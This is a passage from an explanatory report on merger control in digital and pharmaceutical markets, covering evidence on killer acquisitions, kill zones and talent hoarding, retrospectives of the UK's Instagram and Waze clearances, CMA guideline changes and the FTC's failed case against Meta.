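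Affeldt and Kesler identified competitors from the apps that the Play Store listed as similar at the time of the purchase, which gave them 47 groups of rivals. They then compared the rivals of apps that one of the firms had already bought with the rivals of apps it would buy later. General trends in the app market should affect both.

After a purchase, a rival app's chance of releasing an update in a given quarter fell by 2.8 percentage points. Updates that added features became rarer too, not just bug fixes. Rivals' prices and data requests did not change. Developers with several apps shifted effort to markets without a purchase, and fewer new apps entered the affected markets.

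Some of the lost innovation therefore moved elsewhere, and the overall loss is smaller than the fall in one market suggests. App updates are a rough measure of innovation, and the comparison assumes that the two groups of rivals would have followed the same path without the acquisitions. If the five firms tend to buy when a market is maturing, rivals might have slowed down anyway. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that purchases by the five firms can weaken competition across many small markets at once.

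Ivaldi, Petit and Ünekbaş (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from European Merger Cases*. They point out that closing a product need not weaken competition, since its customers may move to rivals and make them stronger. In their view, a harmful deal of this kind should eliminate the target's product, weaken competing firms, and slow entry and innovation.

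They looked for these effects after nine deals that the European Commission had examined, including Microsoft's purchases of Skype and LinkedIn and Google's purchase of Fitbit. Their evidence came mostly from the annual reports that competitors file with the American stock market regulator, which describe the rivals a company faces and its sales. Ivaldi and colleagues found none of the three effects after any of the nine deals. (Microsoft did close Skype in 2025, but that was more than thirteen years after buying it.)

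The researchers acknowledge that their sample of nine cases is small, but how the cases were selected is a bigger problem. Killer acquisitions are most likely among small purchases that no authority examines, and these were large deals that the Commission had already reviewed. *Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype than reality*, an earlier summary of the project from the Toulouse School of Economics, counted only 14 Commission cases in which one of the five firms was the buyer. The FTC found 616 purchases that these firms had never reported in the United States. The nine cases are reasonable evidence that the Commission did not clear obvious killer acquisitions, but they cannot rule out harm from deals it never saw. They also do not conflict with the app study, which mostly covers much smaller companies.

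Ivaldi and colleagues also report that a draft of Gautier and Lamesch's paper counted only one killer acquisition among the 175 deals, and that the published version dropped the count.

### Whether review would reduce investment in start-ups

As with drug projects, the prospect of a sale may persuade people to start technology companies. Investors in a start-up usually recover their money when it goes public or another company buys it. Bottan and Gautier cite research by Ederer and Pellegrino which found that sale has become the main route. If authorities block more sales to large firms, investors may fund fewer start-ups. This is the main downside cited against stricter review.

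Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales argue the opposite, that an incumbent's purchases can create a "kill zone", a part of the market that investors avoid. As Affeldt and Kesler summarise it, the purchases lower the payoff that new entrants can expect. The argument is that customers who expect a platform to buy a new service and build it into its own have little reason to switch to the service early. The service then attracts fewer users, which makes it worth less to any buyer.

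Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose a start-up costs 9 to found and has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, it is worth 100 to a large buyer and 80 as an independent company.

- If sales are always allowed, the expected return is 10, so investors fund it.
- If the law bans sales to large firms, the expected return falls to 8 and they don't.
- If authorities block one sale in five, the expected return is 9.6 and they still do.
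- If sales are always allowed but customers hold back, and the chance of success falls to 8%, the expected return is 8 and investors stay away.

A ban on acquisitions would do much more harm than a moderate increase in the number of blocked deals. Whether the kill zone discourages more investment in startups than the prospect of a sale encourages depends on how customers behave, which has to be measured.

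Studies of how acquisitions affect venture capital have reached different results. Kamepalli and colleagues found that funding for similar start-ups fell after large purchases by Facebook and Google. Prado and Bauer studied a much larger set of purchases by all five firms and found that funding rose. Each result has another possible explanation. Large purchases may come near the peak of a sector's popularity, after which funding would fall anyway. Funding may rise after smaller purchases because large firms and investors are chasing the same new technology. The results may also differ because of the size of the purchases, since a very large one can signal that a platform intends to dominate a market, while a small one mainly shows founders that they can sell. Barnett, who is sceptical of both theories, considers the evidence for kill zones meagre.

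Data on new products give the kill zone somewhat more support. Affeldt and Kesler found that fewer apps entered markets after a purchase, which fits the idea, though they could not observe why developers stayed away. Columbia Business School's *Big App Acquisitions in Apple's iOS Ecosystem Stifle Competition and Innovation* reports that Lori Yue of Columbia University and her co-authors also found that developers that bought smaller apps in Apple's App Store gained advantages that discouraged new competitors. The buyers there were app developers, so the effect may not be limited to the largest firms.

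The cost argument is also somewhat weaker now that the five firms buy far fewer start-ups. In the data Bottan and Gautier collected for their later paper, the firms made 153 purchases from 2015 to 2017 and only 47 from 2022 to July 2025. Purchases of companies no more than three years old, with at most 50 employees, fell from 62 to five. Stricter review of these buyers would therefore block few sales of very young companies. But if fear of regulators caused part of the decline, as Bottan and Gautier think possible, founders may already be losing sales. The count also leaves out purchases by the firms' subsidiaries, and it may miss reverse acquihires such as Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

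None of these studies measures how the chance of a sale affects funding for AI labs in particular. A lab that needs a lot of money before it earns any may depend on large firms more than an app developer does, in which case blocking its sale would do more harm.

### What happens to the researchers

The staff who make a research lab worth buying are free to leave. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, studied this with 15,318 inventors at companies acquired in 1,375 biotech takeovers between 1990 and 2010. They identified the inventors from patents each company filed in the five years before its sale, then followed their later patents under any employer. They compared these inventors with inventors at companies that were acquired later, because companies that never attract a buyer may differ from those that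 do.

Over the five years after a takeover, inventors were 13.5 percentage points more likely to have left than those in the comparison group, and 6.3 points more likely to have stopped patenting. Patent filings per inventor fell by about 13% (13.6 log points). The fall was about 30% (35 log points) when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of importance. The losses became clear within two years, with no clear recovery after five.

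The departure figure may include people who stayed, because Verginer and colleagues could not see who employed each inventor. They counted inventors as having left once they stopped filing patents for either company, so a scientist who stayed but stopped patenting after becoming a manager would count as a departure.

The sample selection may also exaggerate the fall in patenting. Every inventor in the sample filed a patent in the five years before their company was sold. The comparison group's companies were sold later, so its members must have filed at some point in the five years before that later sale, while inventors whose companies had already been sold may not have filed again. Some decline would therefore appear even if acquisitions had no effect. The team also compared the inventors with similar people at companies that nobody bought and got consistent results, though from fewer than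 a hundred deals. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

Output fell more for inventors who stayed with the buyer than for those who left. It fell most for people who had worked almost entirely for the acquired company, and less for those whose earlier patents covered the same fields as the buyer's. Inventors who shared at least four patent categories with the buyer were less likely to leave and became more productive. If this applies to AI, the labs most at risk of a drop in output are those whose research has little to do with the buyer's.

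Studies of start-up acquisitions by J. Daniel Kim, and by Ng and Stuart, show that people who join a large company through an acquisition are more likely to leave than people it hired directly. One reason may be that they chose to work at a start-up and did not choose the buyer. Benkert and colleagues, who review this work, add that the buyer's plans may not suit these employees. Kim also found, according to Verginer and colleagues, that takeovers lead more employees to start their own companies. That is bad for the buyer, but it may help competition if the new companies become rivals.

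Buyers know that key staff may leave, and they pay to reduce that risk. In the FTC's data on unreported purchases, 79% of deals included deferred or conditional pay for founders and key employees, and about 77% barred them from working for a competitor. These terms can keep people in place for a few years, but they do not give staff any say over what they work on.

There is very little comparable evidence on AI. Bottan and Gautier's figures cover products, and there appears to be no large study of how much researchers publish after a company buys their lab. Papers list their authors' employers, so such a study would be possible, but the sample would be small. It would also have to separate the effect of the takeover from a wider trend, since several AI companies have become more secretive about their research whether or not anyone bought them. Like the drug studies, it would provide little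 evidence about safety governance.

Retention may not be the only problem, because a buyer can also want a team mainly to keep it away from someone else. Benkert and colleagues model this "talent hoarding" with two rival firms, either of which can buy a start-up that competes with neither of them. The start-up's team may suit a firm well or badly, and one firm can bid first.

Suppose each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10 on its own. If the team suits the buyer, the buyer earns 130 and its rival 70. If it doesn't, the buyer earns 106 and its rival 95. A badly suited firm that pays 10 for the start-up ends up with 96, less than the 100 it started with. It may still buy, because the other firm may turn out to be a good match and buy the team, which would leave the first firm with 70. When the chance of that is above about 13%, the first firm does better by buying the team first. The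 start-up then closes, and its staff go to the firm that has less use for them.

Barnett and other critics of stricter review often defend a buyer that closes a start-up's products by saying that it wanted the staff. A model by Benkert and colleagues shows that this defence is incomplete, because hiring the staff can itself be wasteful, even if the start-up would never have competed with the buyer. It can also harm the staff, because in the model firms that hoard talent hire more people in good times and, under some conditions, lay more of them off in a downturn.

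Banning such deals would not always help. Badly suited firms have little to fear when good matches are rare, so they don't hoard, and most of the deals are useful when good matches are common. A ban would help most between these extremes, where an authority would struggle to tell useful deals from hoarding.

Hoarding is also less likely when several firms bid at once, when the start-up can bargain hard, or when there are many competitors. Benkert and colleagues expect it mainly with young start-ups that one large firm discovers before the others. A famous AI lab usually has several potential buyers, so by their reasoning hoarding is less likely there than with a small, little-known team.

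## Cleared digital mergers re-examined: Instagram, Waze and others

Economists use merger retrospectives to try to determine whether an authority was wrong to clear a particular deal, which counting closed products cannot settle. The method suits goods with prices, such as beer. It was much harder to apply to the digital deals that the CMA commissioned the economic consultancy Lear to re-examine, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's purchase of the navigation app Waze.

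### How a retrospective works

Suppose two bakeries merge, and over the next year the price of a loaf rises from £1.00 to £1.10 in towns where both had sold bread. The rise alone is weak evidence that the merger raised prices, because flour may have become more expensive. In similar towns where only one of the bakeries sold bread, the price rose from £1.00 to £1.04. If prices in all the towns would have risen by the same amount without the merger, the merger added about 6p to the price of a loaf. The second set of towns is the comparison group, and its 4p rise is the counterfactual, an estimate of how much prices would have risen anyway.

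The same calculation works for quality, product range or the entry of new competitors, if the researcher can measure them in both groups. It is hard to find a comparison group that faces the same costs as the merging companies but isn't affected by the merger.

In June 2008 the US Justice Department let the brewers SABMiller and Molson Coors combine their American businesses as MillerCoors, without conditions. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, officials expected savings on shipping because each company could brew at the other's plants. They also thought Miller and Coors competed mainly with the market leader, Anheuser-Busch, rather than each other.

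*Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (Miller and Weinberg, 2017) found that prices rose abruptly just after the deal at both MillerCoors and Anheuser-Busch. A researcher using Anheuser-Busch as the comparison group would have seen the two companies' prices rise together and concluded that the merger had no effect. Miller and Weinberg also had data on imported brands such as Corona and Heineken, which compete less directly with the big American brands.

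They modelled what brewers would have charged if each had kept setting its prices independently. Actual prices were 6% to 8% higher than in the model, and markups (the gap between price and cost) 17% to 18% higher. They also cite documents suggesting that the deal may have helped the two largest brewers coordinate their prices. The Justice Department had focused on whether MillerCoors would raise prices on its own, so its theory of harm was too narrow.

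### What many retrospectives show

In a 2015 book, the economist John Kwoka collected retrospectives of 42 mergers and seven similar arrangements, and concluded that American agencies had been too lenient. In deals that the agencies had allowed with remedies, prices rose by an average of 7.05% after divestitures and 16.03% after promises about conduct. In the American Antitrust Institute's *Reviving Merger Control* (2018), Kwoka called for more retrospectives and strict limits on remedies, especially promises about conduct.

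Vita and Osinski, two economists at the FTC, disputed the conclusions of Kwoka's book in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. Kwoka replied, and Vita (2018) answered him in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*. The remedy averages came from only ten cases, and Kwoka had conceded that three of them did not measure the effect of a remedy. Removing one of the three cut the average rise after divestitures from 7.0% to 5.6%. Some cases dated from the 1970s, and transport regulators had decided others. Kwoka published no standard errors, so readers could not tell whether the averages differed from zero by more than chance.

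Vita was defending his own employer, but he is right that seven cases are too few to show whether remedies generally work or fail.

Another weakness of such surveys is that economists tend to study mergers that attracted attention, and journals tend to publish striking results. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) avoided this by studying every American deal above $280 million that combined competing makers of packaged consumer goods between 2006 and 2017. The sample contained 47 deals affecting 129 product markets. The paper compared prices before and after each deal, controlling for ingredient costs, household income and existing trends.

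In the latest version of the study, from August 2025, the average price change ranges from a 0.6% fall to a 1.0% rise, depending on the method. Bhattacharya and colleagues reported a 1.5% rise in their first version, so the average is sensitive to how they measure it. The spread across markets is more informative. With their main method, prices fell by at least 2.1% in a quarter of the markets and rose by at least 3.7% in another quarter.

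A small average price change does not show that the agencies were strict enough. If an authority clears nine mergers that each cut prices by 1% and one that raises them by 9%, the average change is zero, but the authority has still cleared a harmful deal. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest expected price rise that led the American agencies to act, and put it at 4.8% to 6.3%. In their model, lowering this threshold to 2.5% would reduce the average price change by 1.1 percentage points and block hardly any mergers that would have cut prices, but the agencies would have to challenge almost four times as many deals.

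The study's sample contains only large deals. For smaller ones, it cites Feng and co-authors, who found that drug prices rose more after mergers below the American reporting thresholds. That fits the clustering of deals between companies with overlapping drugs just under the threshold.

Competition authorities also study their own past merger decisions. The *Report on Ex Post Merger Evaluation* by Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, found that 17 of 35 authorities surveyed had evaluated at least one within a decade. The FTC runs a merger retrospective programme and keeps a public bibliography of such studies. In 2017 its staff reported on 89 of the agency's merger orders and found that selling a whole working business restored competition more often than selling a limited package of assets. A Danish review found that divestitures and similar remedies usually worked but promises about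 conduct usually did not.

The Austrian authority predicted harm from two linked mobile phone mergers in 2012 and objected to them, but the European Commission and an Austrian court cleared them. The authority later estimated that the mergers had raised prices by 10% to 15%. Prices began to fall again in 2015, when new operators entered.

### What the British authority knew about Instagram

Digital mergers seldom allow this kind of measurement. *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019), which Lear wrote for the CMA, gives two reasons why the usual techniques failed. The main worry was often that the target would become a competitor later, so its position before the sale was a poor guide to its future without the sale. The deals were also global, so no unaffected country could serve as a comparison group. Lear's team instead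 asked whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence available, then traced what happened to the market.

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, published its clearance of the Instagram deal on 14 August 2012, according to its case page, *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012). Instagram was a free photo app with 13 employees and no revenue. Facebook had agreed to pay about $1 billion for it and had recently launched its own photo app.

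The OFT first considered competition between the two photo apps. Several other apps had more downloads than Facebook's, so it concluded that they were stronger competitors to Instagram. But people often download a free app and stop using it, so time spent is a better measure. In September 2012 the average British user spent more than three times as long on Instagram as on Photobucket, a rival photo app. Total time was also higher on Instagram than on Twitter, at 16.4 million minutes against 12.2 million, though these data left out phones connected to Wi-Fi.

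Those figures are for the month after the decision, so the OFT could not have used them. It could probably have obtained similar data for earlier months, and Argentesi and colleagues think it should have, because the companies it consulted disagreed about how much time people spent on the app.

The OFT then asked whether Instagram might become a social network that sold advertising. Instagram's user base had grown more than fifteenfold in about a year, which the OFT took as a sign that new apps could expand easily and that their popularity might be a fad. One of Facebook's competitors told the OFT that Instagram could add social features cheaply, and that a large, engaged user base was what others would struggle to copy. One advertiser compared Instagram to Facebook before Facebook began selling advertising space, while another saw no real opportunity in Instagram. The OFT concluded that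 Instagram was not well placed to compete with Facebook in the short run, and that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft were the main competitors for brand advertising.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, saw the market differently. In an email to the company's finance chief, quoted by Corbetta and Perkins in *Frameworks for Dynamic Competition*, he wrote that "what we're really buying is time" and that successful social products are hard to displace. He later told Congress that the FTC had seen the documents in 2012. Corbetta and Perkins, economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, see no reason to think the OFT had not seen them too, but the OFT redacted its findings on internal documents from the published decision. The FTC closed its own 2012 investigation without action by a 5–0 vote, and much later sued Facebook's parent company over the purchase.

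### The advertisers the analysis left out

The largest gap that Argentesi and colleagues found in the OFT's review concerned advertising. Facebook is free to users and earns its revenue from companies that want their attention. The OFT mostly compared what the two apps did for users and did not examine how advertisers choose between platforms.

If different companies own Facebook and Instagram and both sell advertising, a shoe company that wants to reach someone who uses both apps can turn to one when the other charges too much. After a merger, it has to buy from the same owner either way, unless that person also uses a third network. Authorities had usually found it reassuring that people use several networks, since they can leave one easily. Argentesi and colleagues argue that this overlap is a reason for concern when it is between the merging companies themselves.

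A merger can also make a platform larger and its advertising better targeted. Advertisers benefit from both, but rivals may find it harder to catch up, especially if one of them might otherwise have bought the target. The OFT did not explore these possibilities either, or what Facebook could do by combining the two companies' data.

The same gap affected a question the OFT did examine, whether Facebook would stop people from posting Instagram photos on rival networks. Outside lawyers had expected this to be the central issue, and one quoted by Out-Law News thought it likely to cause competition concerns. The OFT reasoned that some users would leave Instagram if they could no longer post elsewhere, making the tactic unprofitable. But Instagram had no revenue, so losing those users would have cost Facebook little, and any of them who spent more time on Facebook instead would have brought in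 advertising money.

At the end of 2012 Instagram stopped its photos from appearing directly in Twitter feeds and left only a link. The change resembles the harm the OFT had dismissed. Argentesi and colleagues interpret it cautiously, because Instagram was by then becoming a social network, and competitors do not normally display each other's content.

### What happened to Instagram

Under Facebook, Instagram added direct messages, video and advertising, and used Facebook's servers, sales staff and anti-spam systems. Its monthly users in the UK rose from 14 million in March 2015 to 26 million in September 2018.

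Over the same period, Facebook's share of the time people in Britain spent on social networks fell from 86% to 58%. Instagram's share rose from 4% to 11%, and that of Snapchat, a newer rival, reached 18%. The merged company's share of users' time therefore fell, but Facebook's British advertising revenue doubled and its revenue per hour of use quadrupled. In 2018 Instagram earned £649 million in Britain, about ten times Snapchat's £66 million, from a smaller share of users' time.

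Retrospectives of free services such as Instagram can't track a consumer price, as a beer study can with the price of a six-pack. Argentesi and colleagues used revenue per hour as a stand-in for advertising prices, which works only if every network shows the same number of adverts per hour. If Facebook had shown twice as many, its revenue per hour could have doubled with no change in the price of an advert, and the harm would have fallen on users instead of advertisers. High revenue could also mean that Facebook had improved its advertising, for example by no longer showing the same person the same advert on both Facebook and Instagram, which saves advertisers money and annoys people less.

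It is harder to tell what Instagram would have become on its own. Argentesi and colleagues describe two possibilities. It might have grown into a popular network and a strong competitor to Facebook, which the merger then removed. Or it might have stalled because it lacked servers and a way to make money. In that case the merger removed no strong rival, though it may still have helped Facebook compete with newer networks. They found no evidence to show which was more likely.

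Snapchat is the closest comparison, and it can support either account. It became popular without Facebook's help, which suggests that Instagram could have done so too. But it earned little from its users' attention, which suggests that Facebook's advertising expertise mattered. The comparison is also imperfect because the merger left Snapchat competing with Facebook and Instagram under one owner. In August 2016 Instagram launched Stories, a feature that its chief executive acknowledged copying from Snapchat. Some of Snapchat's weakness may therefore be a result of the merger, just as Anheuser-Busch's price rises were a result of its rivals' merger.

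### Waze

Waze gave drivers directions using maps and traffic reports from its users. The OFT cleared Google's purchase of Waze on 11 November 2013. It reasoned that Waze had too few users in Britain to build maps as good as Google's, that its future growth was uncertain, and that other apps, especially Apple Maps, would keep competing with Google Maps.

Apple Maps ran only on Apple's devices, which made up about 30% of British smartphone sales, while Android phones made up 55%. If Google had filled the Android version of its maps with adverts, Android users could not have switched to Apple Maps without buying a new phone. The OFT did not check whether Google could treat the two groups of users differently. The OFT also had evidence that Waze was a closer rival than its size suggested. In September 2012, Apple recommended Waze to its customers as one of the alternatives while it repaired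 its own faulty maps.

The OFT found that Waze was not yet large enough to benefit from "significant and insuperable network effects". Argentesi and colleagues think the OFT should instead have asked whether network effects could speed up Waze's growth, since each new driver improved its maps, which could attract more drivers. The OFT's doubts had some basis, because Waze's downloads in Europe were below forecast.

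The OFT also paid little attention to how navigation apps make money. The apps can sell adverts for nearby shops, and they collect location data that helps companies target adverts elsewhere. Once Google owned Waze, drivers who switched from Google Maps to Waze still gave Google their location data.

By January 2015 Google Maps had 66% of navigation app users in Britain, Apple Maps 30% and Waze 2%. On Android, Google Maps had 95%. These figures probably understate Waze's importance to drivers, because they may include people who opened Google Maps only to look at a street or plan a walk. Google and Waze shared data and infrastructure after the deal, and Argentesi and colleagues think this improved both apps.

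If Google had not bought Waze, Waze might have grown with its own resources or another company's money, been sold to a competitor such as Apple, or disappeared. Argentesi and colleagues could not determine which would have happened. Other large technology companies had approached Waze without buying it, but most of those talks took place around the same time as Google's, and Google's interest may have deterred them.

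### Travel sites and books

Priceline, the owner of Booking.com, bought Kayak, a travel price comparison site. The OFT cleared the deal in May 2013, partly because Kayak's share of revenue was small. But booking sites charge hotels much larger commissions than comparison sites do, so revenue was a poor measure of Kayak's importance to travellers. The OFT also assumed that people would notice if Kayak began to favour its new owner. Argentesi and colleagues later found that Kayak's results did favour Booking.com, but they thought Kayak was too small for this to shut out rivals.

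Expedia's purchase of Trivago, a similar comparison site, met neither the turnover test nor the share of supply test, so the OFT had no power to assess it. Two similar deals in the same year received different treatment because the targets' British businesses differed in size.

The team came closest to an ordinary retrospective with Amazon's purchase of The Book Depository, an online bookseller, which the OFT cleared in October 2011. Across 7,014 titles, Amazon's average price was 1.5% higher nine weeks after the decision. For a set of best-sellers, where The Book Depository had mattered less to Amazon, it was 3.1% higher. If the merger had let Amazon raise prices, prices in the larger set should have risen more. However, nine weeks is a short period, and the data did not cover the full range of books on offer.

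### Gaps in the analysis and errors in the decision

Argentesi and colleagues found gaps in the OFT's analysis of all four deals it reviewed, but wrote that these "do not undermine the legitimacy" of the decisions. They considered the Kayak and Book Depository clearances relatively uncontroversial. Commentators often cite Instagram as the case that authorities got wrong. Argentesi and colleagues thought the Instagram and Waze clearances may have been missed chances for challengers to emerge, but that both deals probably also produced benefits.

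Whether a merger decision turned out well is a separate question from whether the analysis behind it was good. To prove that the OFT's decision on Instagram was wrong, a critic must show that Instagram would probably have become a strong rival on its own, and that losing this rival harmed people more than Facebook's help benefited them. Instagram's later success doesn't establish either point, because Facebook was running the company by then.

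A narrower criticism, that the OFT should have referred these deals for closer scrutiny, needs no such proof. The OFT could not prohibit a merger itself, but it could refer one to the Competition Commission for an in-depth investigation. A referral required only a realistic prospect of harm. Argentesi and colleagues doubted that the evidence on Waze would have been enough to block the deal, but the evidence they collected on both Waze and Instagram makes a better case for referral than for prohibition. The published Instagram decision was ten pages long. A longer investigation could have obtained usage data and asked advertisers how they chose between platforms, though it might still have ended in clearance.

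Under the legal test, an authority can also clear mergers that harm consumers on average. Suppose a target has a 30% chance of becoming a strong rival on its own. If it would have become one, consumers lose 10 from the merger; otherwise they gain 2 from its efficiencies. Clearing many such deals would leave consumers worse off by an average of 1.6 per deal (30% of 10, minus 70% of 2). But an authority that must find harm more likely than not would clear all of them. Blocking them all would leave consumers better off overall, though the authority would be wrong about seven deals in ten.

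Argentesi and colleagues mainly recommend that authorities accept more uncertainty about what a target might become. They argue that potential competitors matter more in digital markets, where few companies can challenge the incumbent, so a mistaken clearance may do more harm there than elsewhere. They admit that authorities would then block some harmless mergers and lose some cases in court.

Corbetta and Perkins are more doubtful that a bolder approach would have changed the result. They reassessed the Instagram decision using criteria that the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal set out in 2022, in a case about another Facebook acquisition. The criteria include the buyer's motives, the price, how easily others could copy the target's success, and whether the target could make money. The $1 billion price for a company without revenue might have prompted a closer look, but some observers in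 2012 thought Facebook had overpaid. Corbetta and Perkins conclude that the deal might well have gone through anyway. They think the OFT's mistakes were in how it read the facts, and that officials cannot be expected to judge start-ups' prospects better than the companies that buy and sell them.

### What the UK changed

The CMA published the Lear report in June 2019 and invited comments on its merger guidelines at the same time (*Assessment of merger control decisions in digital markets*, 2019). It issued new *Merger assessment guidelines* in March 2021.

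The previous guidelines, from 2010, had only a short passage on companies that restrain an incumbent by threatening to enter its market. A company was more likely to count as such a threat if it could enter within a year and without large costs it could not recover. Under the 2021 guidelines, the CMA can object to a merger that reduces "dynamic competition" by weakening companies' incentives to innovate or expand into new areas. It need not identify a specific product on which the two companies will compete, and the guidelines set no time limit for entry. Argentesi and colleagues had asked for a longer horizon than the two years British authorities normally used.

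Google's purchase of DeepMind became public two months after the OFT cleared the Waze deal. If the OFT had reviewed the DeepMind purchase, it would have applied the 2010 guidelines to a research lab with little revenue. It would probably have cleared the purchase, since it had just cleared the Waze deal even though Waze had a working product and a growing user base. Under the 2021 guidelines, it could have considered whether Google and DeepMind were competing to develop AI, but it would still have needed evidence that DeepMind was likely to succeed.

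Since late 2024, the CMA has put more emphasis on making mergers easier to complete. Its chief executive announced the "4Ps" framework (pace, predictability, proportionality and process) in November 2024, and the agency adopted it in a charter for merging companies in March 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst. The CMA says the framework supports growth, investment and business confidence, in line with the government's instructions. The proposed closed lists for share of supply and material influence date from the same period.

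The change is clearest on remedies. When the CMA prohibited Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in 2023, it argued that promises about conduct are especially hard to design for young, fast-changing markets because nobody can foresee what they will need to cover. Ashurst's *CMA publishes revised guidance on merger remedies* explains that the revised guidance of December 2025 looks set to give such promises a greater role. The Danish review and Kwoka's small sample offer evidence against this shift, as does an Italian review that advised using these promises only when a divestiture is difficult or the problem is temporary.

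In January 2026 the CMA began reviewing how it treats efficiencies that help a merged company compete harder, according to its consultation page, *Draft revised guidance on our approach to assessing merger efficiencies* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer, in *CMA's draft revised merger efficiencies guidance* (2026), places the review within the government's wider effort to promote growth. The final text replaced the efficiencies section of the CMA's merger guidelines for investigations that formally begin on or after 3 September 2026. The rest of the guidelines, including the 2021 passages on dynamic competition, did not change.

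Efficiencies would matter a great deal in a new case like Instagram, because Argentesi and colleagues found that the Instagram merger had produced efficiencies whichever counterfactual they used. The OFT did not have to weigh efficiencies in 2012 because it had found no harm for them to offset.

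## The Meta trial: challenging acquisitions years later

The re-examinations of the Instagram deal had no legal force, but in the United States the FTC asked a court to undo it. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC let both deals through, then sued over them in December 2020. The case went to trial in April 2025, by which time Facebook had renamed itself Meta. Judge James Boasberg ruled in Meta's favour on 18 November 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The case is the best available evidence on whether an American court will undo a deal that regulators allowed years earlier, though Boasberg based his decision on the state of the market in 2025 and did not rule on whether the purchases had harmed competition.

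### What the FTC had to prove

The FTC sued Meta under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. A company breaks this law if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power by means other than competing well. The agency said that Meta had held a monopoly since 2011 in "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It said Meta's only competitors in that market were Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

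The FTC called the two purchases part of a "buy-or-bury scheme", according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions*. It used Meta's own messages as evidence of motive. The 2020 complaint quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete", and the 2012 email about buying time supports the same reading. The FTC argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would build its own social network.

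Boasberg never ruled on these messages because they concern how Meta kept its monopoly power, and he found that it had none. WhatsApp was also left out of the analysis because both sides agreed that it was not in the same market as Facebook and Instagram.

Supporters of the FTC say the purchases are evidence of monopoly power. MLex's *American Antitrust Institute backs US FTC's case against Meta on appeal* (2026) quotes the Institute's argument that a company without such power gains little by paying billions for a nascent competitor, since other entrants would remain. But a company may pay billions for a business because it expects the business to grow, and a price paid in 2012 is poor evidence of power in 2025.

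### TikTok, YouTube and the boundaries of the market

Courts usually define a market by asking whether a hypothetical monopolist could profitably raise prices by about 5% above the competitive level. If a company that owned every ferry across a river could do this, ferries are a market of their own. If too many passengers would take the bus instead, the market includes buses. Because Facebook and Instagram are free, Boasberg asked whether their owner could profitably make them about 5% worse, for example by showing more adverts, without losing too much of people's time to other apps.

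Nobody had measured that directly, so he relied on how people used the apps. Only 17% of the time Americans now spend on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, goes to content from friends. Most of their time on Instagram goes to Reels, short videos that an algorithm chooses from strangers' accounts. Meta added Reels in 2020 to compete with TikTok, which had arrived in the United States two years earlier.

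Boasberg thought the best evidence was an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked the phone use of 6,000 people for four weeks, then paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds. For each other app, he divided its share of the freed time by its share of their phone time before the payments began. An app that had taken 10% of a person's phone time and received 20% of the freed time would score 2. A score above 1 means the app got more than its usual share, which suggests that people were choosing it as a replacement.

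| App used instead | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

TikTok and YouTube both scored higher than Snapchat, which the FTC counted as a competitor. The highest score was Instagram's, among people paid to use Facebook less. That fits the FTC's claim that Facebook had bought a close competitor, but Boasberg used the experiment only to decide which apps belonged in the market.

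Several service interruptions gave similar results. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a comparison group built from other countries, Facebook use had not changed and Instagram use had risen by about 25%. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, the largest share of the extra time spent on other apps went to TikTok, followed by YouTube.

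Boasberg admitted that the evidence from bans and outages did not show how people respond to a small fall in quality, since both remove an app altogether. But the FTC had no data of its own on what people switched to. He also took Meta's spending of about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 as a sign that it was responding to real competition.

The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket after it starts selling pet food. The supermarket now competes with pet shops, but nobody can buy a week's groceries at a pet shop. Boasberg replied that people were already leaving Facebook and Instagram for TikTok before Reels existed, so TikTok must have been replacing friends' posts as well. The data support his view that TikTok competes for users' time, which is what Meta sells to advertisers. They are weaker evidence that TikTok replaces friends' posts, because someone who watches TikTok during an outage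 may not have found another way to see a friend's wedding photos.

With TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent, far too little for a monopoly. With TikTok but not YouTube included, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54% and falling. Boasberg cited an appeals court's observation that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power at a share below 75%, so including TikTok alone was enough to defeat the FTC's case.

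The FTC's choice of expert also hurt its case. Scott Hemphill, a law professor, had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him, and Boasberg doubted that he had approached the evidence with an open mind.

### Testing for a monopoly at a monopoly price

The imagined-monopolist test can miss a monopoly that already exists. Suppose a ferry trip costs 2 to provide, and competing ferries charge 2. A single owner would charge 6, carry 40 passengers an hour and make a profit of 160 an hour. If it raised the fare 5%, to 6.30, three passengers would switch to the bus and its profit would fall to about 159. An investigator who started from a fare of 6 would conclude that buses stop the owner from raising its prices, and that it has no monopoly. An investigator who started from 2 would find that a single owner could easily profit from a 5% rise.

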